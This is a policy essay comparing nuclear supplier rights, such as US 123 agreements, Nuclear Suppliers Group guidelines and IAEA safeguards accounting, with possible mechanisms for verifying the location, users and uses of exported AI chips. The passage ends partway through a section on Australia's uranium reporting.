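# Nuclear supplier rights as a model for seeing how exported AI chips are used

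## Why compare exported AI chips with exported nuclear material?

Nuclear supplier rights are claims that a country keeps over reactors, fuel and related equipment after exporting them. The exporting country (the supplier state) may refuse certain later uses, require reports and, in some circumstances, demand the goods back from the country where they ended up (the host state). The question is whether countries that export advanced AI chips could keep similar rights, and how much those rights would let them see of how the chips are used.

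A government can require the owners of data centres on its own soil to report what they run, and it can send inspectors to check. It has no such power in another country, even over a data centre full of chips that its own companies designed and its own officials licensed for export. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty technical mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware, names this and privately owned machines outside the cloud as the main limits of domestic regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a state might set itself up as a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, where developers could train powerful models beyond the reach of other countries' rules.

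### Chips, training runs and weights

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random, so its output is useless at first. During a training run, thousands of accelerators process a large body of text, images or other data, measure how far the model's output is from the data, and shift each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. The result is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it and run the model without repeating the training. Running a finished model is called inference, and the accelerators that train a model this month may well be used for inference the next.

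A training run consists of arithmetic, so its size can be measured by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format these chips use. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. The total doesn't depend on which chips are used or how long they take. Ten thousand accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 58 days for a run of GPT-4's size, and twenty thousand would need 29. A government that knows only the number of chips therefore knows how much training could happen in a given period, but not whether any did.

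Regulators use FLOP as a proxy for dangerous capabilities because they lack a better measure. Belfield concedes that regulating the capabilities themselves would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas they must plan the computation in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. The proxy is loose because better methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given level of performance. It also depends on honest reporting. Ansari reviewed the EU, American and British approaches and found no independent technical check on the figures that developers report.

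### Where the chips are, who uses them, what they compute

Seeing how a foreign buyer uses exported chips can mean knowing where the chips are, who is using them, or what they are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) accordingly sorts the available checks into those on end location, end user and end use. Each of these levels of visibility requires different evidence, so knowledge at one level does not provide knowledge at the next.

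Evidence of a chip's location is physical. An inspector can read serial numbers in a rack and compare them with export records. Servers at known places can also send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective, though neither is fraud-proof. They cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whose alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already shipped to China.

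Exporters establish who the user is mostly from company registers, ownership filings and the customer's identity documents. These records can expose a front company for a buyer under US restrictions. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks as moderately effective, but add that the checks screen a purchaser before the sale and cannot monitor anyone after it.

The evidence is thinnest on what the chips compute. Avellar and Grunewald offer two methods for checking end use. An exporter can compare the customer's declared purpose with its known business, which they rate as weak, or an auditor can examine how much computing capacity a cloud provider has allotted each customer, which they rate as middling. Neither method involves examining the computation itself. A customer with enough capacity for a very large training run could be training a model, running an existing one for millions of people,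 or simulating the climate. Avellar and Grunewald considered only methods that a government could put in place within about a year, so this gap reflects present practice and may not be permanent.

Because computing power can be rented remotely, knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it or for what. From October 2023, US rules barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it appeared that Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the chips' largest importers. The renter receives no hardware, so an inspector who visited one of these data centres might have found every chip where the export papers put it and learned nothing about the customers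 or their models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which licenses chip exports within the US Commerce Department, has since acknowledged that advances in cloud computing make this kind of access increasingly possible. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the use of their capacity changes.

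### How nuclear exports came to carry conditions

Suppliers rarely keep a claim on goods that are already abroad, but nuclear suppliers have long done so. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to sell reactors and fuel abroad under promises of peaceful use. Section 123 of the act requires a framework agreement with the other country before any significant civil nuclear export, which means reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spread civil nuclear technology and to check whether nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It does this checking through safeguards, a system of material accounting and inspections that at first covered only the materials and plants named in a particular agreement.

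The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, made the bargain general. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, and the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), the standard arrangement since 1971 has been a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether imported or made domestically.

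The treaty also binds exporters. Article III.2 bars them from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define that equipment, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what counted. Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards, according to the group's own history, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

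India had not joined the treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and for which the United States had supplied heavy water. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and so claimed to have kept its word. The suppliers had a promise of peaceful use, but its meaning was open to dispute, and the IAEA had no safeguards on the reactor. A chip exporter whose customer has signed a statement of intended use is in a similar position.

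Supplier governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1974, largely in response to the test, according to Maletta and colleagues. It began with seven states and now has 48. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export law. The US Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which amended the 1954 law. The main changes, according to Kerr and Nikitin, were that states without nuclear weapons had to accept comprehensive safeguards before concluding a cooperation agreement with the United States, and that Congress gained a role in reviewing export licences. Exports were also to stop if a country tested a nuclear device, violated its safeguards agreement or continued weapons-related work. US law also requires a guarantee that nothing transferred will be used for "any nuclear explosive device", which also covers devices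 meant for peaceful explosions.

Secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed a weakness in comprehensive safeguards. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's programme partly to its heavy reliance on mechanical inspections of particular facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including to places that a state has not declared. Maletta and colleagues count 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements at the end of 2024, of which 142 also had an Additional Protocol. Chip inspections would have the same problem if they covered only the data centres that a host state or an operator chose to list.

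These national laws, supplier guidelines and IAEA agreements together contain five kinds of right, some of which the supplier exercises itself and some of which it leaves to the agency:

- Consent: the host state needs the supplier's approval before certain steps, such as passing the goods to a third country.
- Reporting: the host state gives the supplier or the IAEA information about what it has received, moved or produced.
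- Accounting: operators keep records of nuclear material, and the totals must agree with the stock that is physically there.
- Access: inspectors, usually the IAEA's, may enter facilities and examine what they find.
- Return: the supplier may demand its goods back, for instance after the host state explodes a nuclear device.

### What the two goods have in common

Ansari names four features that AI chips share with nuclear material: both are dual-use, require a lot of capital, can be quantified, and come from concentrated supply chains.

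Selling with conditions is more attractive than a ban because nuclear technology and AI chips are both dual-use. A reactor can power a city and also produce plutonium. A cluster of AI chips can train a model that reads medical scans or one that helps with cyberattacks. A supplier that refused all sales would give up the harmless uses, which are the majority, and its own industry's revenue.

Cost limits the number of places to watch. Belfield compares AI training to uranium enrichment because both put a scarce and expensive input through a large industrial process whose output may be dangerous. He projected in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of accelerators and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. An operation of that size is hard to hide, and few companies could pay for it. Both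 goods can also be counted. Inspectors weigh uranium in kilograms, while chips come in units with serial numbers and their computation is measured in FLOP.

Belfield makes a stronger claim about the number of suppliers, that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. He notes that each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These figures do not fully support the claim, because the NSG's dual-use goods are industrial items with some nuclear application, and more firms probably make those than build reactors or enrich uranium. Still, a chip supplier would have to deal with few companies however they are counted, and Belfield thinks that a registry of advanced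 chips could start with reports from only six.

He adds that new generations of chips displace old ones within a few years, so customers who want to stay at the frontier must keep buying. This gives the supplier some continuing hold over them, much as a reactor operator's need for fresh fuel does.

Buyers may have their own reasons to accept scrutiny. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses proposed hardware that would let a chip's owner prove how the chip is used. It notes that the United States has restricted sales to several countries mainly for fear that Chinese firms would gain access to the chips there. Many customers in those countries would want to show that they are complying with their licences, and the report suggests that checks on exported chips could be among the first uses of this hardware. Reactor importers make a similar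 exchange when they accept conditions so that they can buy at all.

All of this assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the most capable models will keep needing huge concentrations of advanced chips. If developers learn to train them with far less computation, or across many scattered sites, the case for his proposals weakens. Ansari adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

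Most proposals in this field borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", for example, follows Article III.2 of the treaty. Member states would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. No such agency exists, and Belfield expects that building these institutions may take years or decades. Supplier rights need only an exporter with something to sell and a buyer willing to accept its terms. The United States was writing such terms into its nuclear agreements more than a decade before the treaty.

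## Which rights does a supplier keep after a nuclear export?

The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, last updated in July 2025, lists 26 agreements in force with 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan. Most run for 30 years. Their details differ, but their main terms are similar because Section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act requires nine guarantees from states without nuclear weapons. The president can exempt an agreement from any of the nine, but Congress must then pass a law approving it. An agreement that contains all nine takes effect after Congress has had 90 days to review it, unless Congress passes a law to stop it.

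### The nine guarantees

Several of the guarantees concern enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, if it enriches the uranium further, material for a bomb. Reprocessing dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a weapon.

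Sorted by kind, the guarantees that Kerr and Nikitin list are these:

| Kind | What the host state guarantees |
|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Safeguards on the transferred material and equipment continue in perpetuity. The IAEA applies comprehensive safeguards in the country. Nobody uses the transfers for a nuclear explosive device or any other military purpose. |
| Consent | The host state obtains US approval before it passes material or secret nuclear data to anyone else, before it enriches or reprocesses material, and before it stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium. |
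| Physical security | The host state keeps the transferred material physically secure. |
| Return | The United States may demand its material and equipment back if the host state explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. |
| Copies | All of these terms also apply to material or plants that the host state makes with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States, meaning unpublished know-how for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. |

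The conditions of use are promises, and the United States relies mainly on the IAEA to check that they are kept. Physical security protects the material from thieves and saboteurs but does not restrain the host government. The consent rights, by contrast, require the host government to submit a plan to the supplier for approval before carrying it out.

An agreement doesn't authorise any particular shipment, so an exporter of reactors or fuel also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent US agency. Under Sections 127 and 128 of the act, the commission must confirm most of the same conditions for the export, including safeguards, physical security and US approval before retransfer or reprocessing. If an export fails these criteria, the president can still authorise it, subject to review by Congress. A host state that keeps buying American fuel needs new licences,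 and each application lets the US government take account of what the country has done since the last one.

Exports of other goods face fewer conditions. The commission can license certain reactor components without a cooperation agreement if the recipient accepts IAEA safeguards on them, rules out explosive use and promises not to transfer them without US consent. Dual-use items don't need a cooperation agreement either, and the Commerce Department controls exports of both these items and AI chips. An AI chip is therefore legally closer to a dual-use machine part than to a reactor, and a government that wanted reactor-style rights over chips would have to add them.

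### When the host state has to ask

The host state must ask the supplier before it passes material to another country or organisation. The supplier's officials cannot judge such a request without knowing what the material is, who has it, who would receive it and why. They therefore learn about a change of location or user before it happens.

A host state needs US consent if it plans to enrich uranium that came from the United States, or material produced with American supplies. Officials would consider which plant would do the work and how far it would enrich the uranium. A request to reprocess shows that the host state intends to hold separated plutonium, and a serious review would cover the quantity, the plant and the purpose. The act also requires US consent for any other "alteration in form or content" of the material, so a host state can't avoid the requirement by choosing an unusual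 chemical treatment.

Under the storage right, the host state needs the supplier's approval before it stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two materials closest to use in a weapon. The supplier should therefore know in advance where the material will be kept.

Running a reactor triggers none of these duties. A host state can burn American fuel in an American reactor for years without asking for consent, as long as it doesn't transfer or reprocess the spent fuel. The consent rights cover physical steps that transfer material from the original buyer to someone else or bring it closer to use in a bomb, so the supplier learns little from them about ordinary operation.

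Consent rights also depend on the host state's honesty. A government that means to divert plutonium will not ask to reprocess it. The right still helps, because it makes a violation easier to prove. In 1974 India could argue that its explosion was consistent with a promise of peaceful use. Whether a plant reprocessed fuel without permission is much harder to dispute, since the supplier either approved it or did not. But the supplier needs another source of information, such as inspections or intelligence, to find out that the reprocessing took place.

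### Plutonium the supplier never shipped

If a supplier kept rights only over the goods it shipped, it would have little claim to plutonium, the most dangerous product of a reactor. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium, absorbs a neutron and decays over several days into plutonium-239.

The act deals with this by extending the guarantees to special nuclear material "produced through the use of" what the United States transferred. Under the US Code text reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the ban on explosive and military use covers material that the host state produces with American nuclear material, equipment or sensitive technology. The right of return and the approval requirement for reprocessing have a similar scope.

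If a country buys an American reactor and loads it with uranium fuel from somewhere else, the United States still has rights over the plutonium in the spent fuel because American equipment was used to produce it. The country may not put that plutonium in a weapon and needs US approval to separate it, and the United States may demand it if the country tests a nuclear device. The same holds for American fuel in another supplier's reactor. If the fuel supplier and the reactor supplier both set such terms, each has a claim on the same plutonium, and the operator has to track both claims in its accounts.

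If the host state uses American know-how to build a reprocessing plant, the guarantee on copies brings the plant and its output under the agreement, even if local firms made every part.

An equivalent clause for AI chips would cover both the hardware and the model weights that a foreign developer produced with it. The exporter would have a legal claim on the result of a training run, but the clause alone would give it no way of knowing that the run had happened.

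### How the United States decides on a request

The United States gives consent under an existing agreement through a "subsequent arrangement", following the procedure in Section 131 of the act. The first case came in August 1978, when the Energy Department told the foreign affairs committees of Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. According to Kerr and Nikitin, such a request now goes through the following steps.

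1. The host state applies, and the relevant agencies consider the proposed arrangement. If the Secretary of State, Energy or Defense, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thinks that it "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department must write an assessment. It normally has 60 days, and the Energy Department cannot conclude the arrangement until it has the document.
2. For transfers of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 5 kilograms of uranium enriched above 20 per cent, the Energy Department also consults the Defense Department on whether the security during the journey would deter theft and sabotage.
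3. The Secretary of Energy determines that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security" and publishes that finding, with a notice of the arrangement, in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. The arrangement cannot take effect for at least 15 days.
4. Because this request involves reprocessing, the Energy Department must also send its reasons to the House and Senate committees and wait for 15 days of continuous session, a count that stops during long recesses. In an emergency, 15 calendar days are enough. The same rule applies if the host state later wants to pass on more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium.
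5. If the reprocessing plant had not handled spent fuel before 10 March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must both judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

In making that last judgment, the two secretaries must give "foremost consideration" to what the act calls timely warning, which means whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the host state could turn the material into a nuclear explosive. For plants that were already reprocessing before the 1978 date, the Secretary of Energy only has to "attempt to ensure" that such conditions exist.

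The timely-warning test compares how long it would take to detect missing material with how long it would take to make a bomb. If a country could build a device from separated plutonium in three weeks, but inspectors checked for missing plutonium only every three months, the warning could easily come too late, however accurate their measurements were. If the plutonium were still in spent fuel, the country would have to reprocess it first, and that delay might make the same inspection schedule good enough. Reprocessing gets special scrutiny because it removes the delay.

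Chip exporters could similarly ask whether they would learn of a training run while it was still going on or only after the developer had the finished weights. A consent system that produced its evidence a year later would help punish violations but not prevent them.

### Case-by-case and advance consent

Between 1978 and 1988, the United States and Japan concluded separate arrangements for transfers of spent fuel. Each request gave the United States new information and a chance to refuse. It also made Japan's fuel plans depend on a series of American decisions, which was difficult because Japan has to plan its fuel supply decades ahead.

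The United States and Japan revised their cooperation agreement in 1988 and added an implementing agreement that gave Japan 30 years of advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The plutonium recovered there had to return to Japan, so the Energy Department also approved a request for 30 years of advance consent to ship it by sea, effective October 1988. The arrangements were controversial, but Congress did not block the cooperation agreement. Its 30-year term ended in July 2018, and it now stays in force until either country ends it.

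A supplier that consents in advance no longer has to make a new decision each time, but it also loses the information that each new request would have contained. To keep following the material, it has to get that information another way, such as through regular reports or access to the plants. Advance consent also makes it harder for the supplier to change its mind, because withdrawing a 30-year promise causes a diplomatic dispute, while refusing one shipment is an ordinary administrative decision.

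US consent for India to reprocess nuclear material applies only to particular facilities. The US–India agreement of 2008 allows India to reprocess US-supplied material and material produced with US supplies, but India must first build a new national reprocessing facility that operates under IAEA safeguards. On 30 July 2010 the two governments signed a subsequent arrangement that sets procedures for two such plants. Congress had 30 days of continuous session to reject it and did not. To reprocess fuel from US-supplied reactors at any further plant, India needs another arrangement with the US, which must also go to Congress.

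According to Kerr and Nikitin, the terms include procedures for US officials to inspect physical protection measures at the new plants and to receive information about them. Such direct access for a supplier is unusual in a system where the IAEA does most of the inspecting. But it covers only physical protection, such as guards, barriers and alarms. Checking these does not measure how much plutonium a plant has separated, which has to be determined through IAEA safeguards.

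The Indian terms suggest that a supplier can stop deciding case by case and still keep some knowledge of what happens to the goods. It can approve a whole programme in advance, limit the approval to known sites, and obtain visits and information in return.

### What the Nuclear Suppliers Group asks for

If only one supplier imposes a condition, the buyer may go to another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines are meant to prevent this by setting a common minimum for its members. The IAEA publishes them in two parts as INFCIRC/254. The latest editions came out on 21 April 2026, according to an NSG presentation (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The presentation's outline of Part 1 largely matches the 2023 text described here.

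Part 1 applies to goods on the trigger list, which covers nuclear material as well as plants and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The list includes reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and related technology. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should export these goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if the state has comprehensive safeguards in force. The recipient government must also formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device, and a company's signature on an end-use form cannot replace that assurance.

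The NSG's 1978 guidelines required safeguards only on the exported material or the associated facility, so a country could import a safeguarded reactor while running an unsafeguarded one elsewhere (Bowen 2021, *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs*). In 1992 the NSG began to require safeguards on all of the recipient's nuclear facilities and material, which made each sale a way to learn about the whole civil programme.

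The requirement allowed exceptions for exports essential to the safe operation of existing facilities and for contracts that predated it. Russia used the safety exception to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors in 2001. China, which joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004, maintained that its reactor sales to Pakistan fell under older commitments. In 2008 the NSG agreed on a separate exception for safeguarded civil sites in India. Bowen notes that critics said these uses of the safety and prior-contract exceptions undermined the requirement.

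The NSG's retransfer rules are less strict than US law. For most trigger-list goods, the original recipient promises that any new recipient will give the same assurances. The supplier's own consent is needed only in more sensitive cases, such as a retransfer of heavy water, weapons-usable material or enrichment equipment, or when the country passing on the goods does not itself require comprehensive safeguards from its customers. These rules also cover trigger-list goods that come from a supplied facility or are made with the help of supplied technology, so the NSG has its own version of the "produced through the use" clause.

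The guidelines also call on suppliers to include provisions for mutual agreement on reprocessing, storage and other handling of weapons-usable material, but only "whenever appropriate and practicable". The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes US approval a standard requirement.

The tightest rules apply to exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants. The recipient must fully comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, follow the NSG guidelines itself and have an agreement with the supplier that provides for permanent safeguards. Since 2011 it has also needed an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, a suitable regional accounting arrangement. Argentina and Brazil, which have no Additional Protocol, qualify through their joint system. The NSG has never agreed to require the protocol for trigger-list exports in general.

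Some of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules on enrichment concern the design of the equipment. Suppliers should try, as far as practicable, to build enrichment plants that cannot produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent, and should seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify the plants to do so. They should deliver equipment that uses established enrichment technologies under conditions that prevent the recipient from copying it. The supplier and the recipient should also consult the IAEA, before construction starts, on design features that make safeguards easier. Suppliers of both enrichment equipment and chips have far more influence over the design before a sale than after it.

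Part 2 of the guidelines covers dual-use goods. The group added it in 1992 after evidence that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had tried to obtain goods the guidelines did not yet cover and use them to build trigger-list equipment. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing by a research centre in Vienna, gives the example of radiation shielding windows. Workers need them to handle radioactive material safely in peaceful facilities, but a weapons laboratory could use them too. The dual-use list sets technical criteria for each item so that ordinary versions can be traded freely. Exports of listed items do not automatically bring IAEA safeguards.

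The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) reproduces the group's description of its own work, which mentions two further tools. Since 2004, a "catch-all" provision has called on governments to be able to control goods on neither list if a buyer intends, or may intend, to use them for a nuclear weapons programme. And when one government refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the others, who must consult it before approving such a transfer. These notices let suppliers see attempted purchases that an exporter working alone would miss. However, the NSG does not decide on licences collectively, so a government that has consulted its partners can still approve the sale.

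### When safeguards end or the host state breaks the terms

Most of these rights depend on the IAEA being able to do its work. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the country stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members may leave. In 2005 the NSG therefore agreed on the principle of fallback safeguards. If the comprehensive agreement ends, the recipient should conclude a new agreement with the IAEA that covers at least the supplied trigger-list goods and whatever it has processed or produced with them.

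If the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the recipient should work out their own verification measures. If the recipient rejects those measures, it should allow the supplier to take back the goods and any trigger-list items derived from them. The supplier could therefore end up doing verification that it normally leaves to the agency, but only if the recipient cooperates.

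The American right of return is also hard to enforce. A government that has tested a nuclear device or ended its safeguards has probably already accepted a serious conflict with its supplier. A reactor that has run for years is large and radioactive, and spent fuel needs heavy shielding, so nobody can remove either quickly without local help. The right gives the United States a clear legal claim to the goods, but the host state still possesses them.

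Agreements can widen the right of return. The one with the United Arab Emirates also lets the United States demand its goods back if the country starts enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. The Atomic Energy Act does not require a right of return in agreements with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so agreements with China or Russia need not include one.

Stopping further exports is easier because the supplier can do it alone. Section 129 of the act requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons if the president determines that it has tested a nuclear device, ended its IAEA safeguards or materially violated them. The same applies if the state has done work of direct significance for making nuclear explosives and has not made enough progress toward stopping it. Any country can lose US nuclear exports if it materially violates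 its cooperation agreement with the United States or helps a state without nuclear weapons acquire them.

A US cut-off takes effect only if the president makes the required determination, and the president can waive the cut-off if it would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger US security. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to overrule the waiver. When the IAEA's board finds a country in breach of its safeguards obligations, the NSG should hold an extraordinary meeting within a month, but each member government decides for itself whether to suspend exports. How much a suspension hurts depends on whether the host state still needs fuel, parts or services and whether it can buy them elsewhere.

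Section 129 also forbids nuclear exports to countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, though this ban can be waived too. The ban generally does not cover radiation monitors, seals, surveillance cameras or equipment for storing or removing hazardous material safely. The United States can therefore cut off a country's nuclear supplies and still send it the equipment that inspectors use to monitor what is already there.

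## How do suppliers keep track of exported material, and how well has it worked?

A right to approve reprocessing or retransfer is of little use to a supplier that doesn't know where its material is. Two sets of accounts can help. The IAEA collects one set from countries under comprehensive safeguards and uses it to check whether any nuclear material has gone missing. Some supplier governments also keep their own accounts to follow the material subject to their conditions.

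### The material balance

Safeguards accounting works like a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator of a plant takes the stock from the last stocktake, adds what has arrived since, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is physically there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The calculation is simplest for material in countable items. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods containing uranium. Suppose a power station starts the year with 200 assemblies, receives 60 new ones and ships out 50 spent ones. It should have 210 left. If inspectors count 209, either an assembly is missing or the records are wrong. Each assembly has its own identification number, so the inspectors can work out which one to look for.

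Inspectors can count spent fuel assemblies exactly, but they can know only approximately how much plutonium is inside. This is because operators normally calculate the amount from how the reactor burned the fuel.

Some plants handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. The operator of a reprocessing plant, for example, has to weigh the material, measure volumes and analyse samples, and each measurement has some error. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes or ends up in the waste. The material unaccounted for (MUF) at such a plant is therefore rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. A MUF of zero doesn't prove that nothing was taken either, because a measurement error can offset a loss.

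The IAEA judges possible losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for waste during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1 per cent in its material balance, the operator can't rule out a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if everyone at the plant measured honestly and competently, they could still be unable to tell from the accounts alone whether that much plutonium had left the building.

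Inspectors also have to limit false alarms, which makes reliable detection harder than the 80 kg figure suggests. Suppose the 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely errors spread, and the errors are normally distributed. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the alarm should go off when the MUF exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 80 kg would then set it off only about one time in four. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be twice the alarm level, about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

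More frequent stocktakes help. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. Under the same rules, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 22 kg in a single month. However, someone who took 5 kg every month would remove 60 kg in a year and probably not stand out in any month. Adding up the months exposes this only if the errors are random and tend to cancel. If an instrument reads 1 per cent low all year, the annual total is still wrong by 80 kg. At large bulk facilities, the IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design. Chips are items, like fuel assemblies, so counting them wouldn't involve this measurement problem.

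### Matching one country's reports with another's

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, each country must keep a national system of accounting for nuclear material. Operators report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. The reports cover the results of stocktakes and any changes in the stock, such as imports, exports and the use of fuel in reactors. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count items, and measure some of the material themselves.

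The IAEA can also check an international shipment by comparing the two governments' reports. If one country reports exporting 1,000 kg of enriched uranium, the other should report receiving about 1,000 kg, though the weights may differ slightly because each country uses its own instruments. If the importing country reports nothing, there may have been a delay, a clerical error or a diversion, and the IAEA can ask both governments to explain. An importing country that wanted to hide a delivery would need the exporting country to leave it out of its reports too.

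The supplier cannot simply consult these accounts. The IAEA treats a country's inventory information as confidential and shares it with other member states only if the parties have agreed, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The supplier knows from its own export records what it shipped. To learn what has happened to the material since, it has to ask the host state or have an arrangement under which the IAEA may pass on the information.

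### Whose uranium is it?

Obligated material is nuclear material that carries conditions owed to a particular supplier. US-obligated material includes material the United States exported and plutonium that other countries produced with American fuel or reactors. Fuel companies routinely mix uranium from several suppliers, and no laboratory test can identify which atoms carry which government's conditions, so companies and governments track obligations in their accounts as shares of the mixed material.

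Suppose a fuel plant mixes 30 kg of US-obligated uranium with 70 kg of uranium of the same enrichment that carries no US obligation. The US obligation then covers 30 per cent of the batch. If the plant ships 40 kg to a customer, 12 kg of the shipment is US-obligated, as is 18 kg of the 60 kg that remains. If a non-American reactor instead burns the entire batch and produces 1 kg of plutonium, 300 grams of that plutonium is US-obligated. In an American reactor, all of it would be, because US conditions also apply to material produced in American equipment.

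Two suppliers may have conditions on the same kilogram, as when an American plant enriches Australian uranium for Japan. The suppliers' claims can therefore add up to more material than exists.

Companies can also exchange obligations without moving any uranium. Suppose a plant in Europe needs to deliver 50 kg of US-obligated uranium to a customer in Japan. Another company in Japan already has 50 kg of uranium with the same form and enrichment but a different obligation. If the relevant agreements allow it, the companies can swap the obligations in their accounts and avoid shipping both lots. The two lots have to be equivalent, since otherwise a company could move a supplier's conditions from sensitive material to something harmless.

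A supplier's "own" material is therefore partly a bookkeeping entry, and its recorded location can change without anyone moving a drum. This is acceptable if the aim is to keep the right quantity of material under the right conditions. But the supplier depends on accurate records of mixing, transfers and exchanges, and an inspector at the plant can't reconstruct a missing entry by examining the uranium.

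IAEA inspectors don't check these entries. US and IAEA officials told GAO that the IAEA does not track obligations and cannot identify how much of the material at a foreign plant is US-obligated. A country may therefore satisfy the IAEA that no material is missing even though a supplier doesn't know where its share is or whether the country should have asked for the supplier's consent.

### Australia asks every year

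Australia requires regular reports from its uranium customers. It sells only to countries that have signed bilateral safeguards agreements with it, and over the past ten years it has exported an average of about 5,550 tonnes a year, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026 Uranium and Thorium* (2026).

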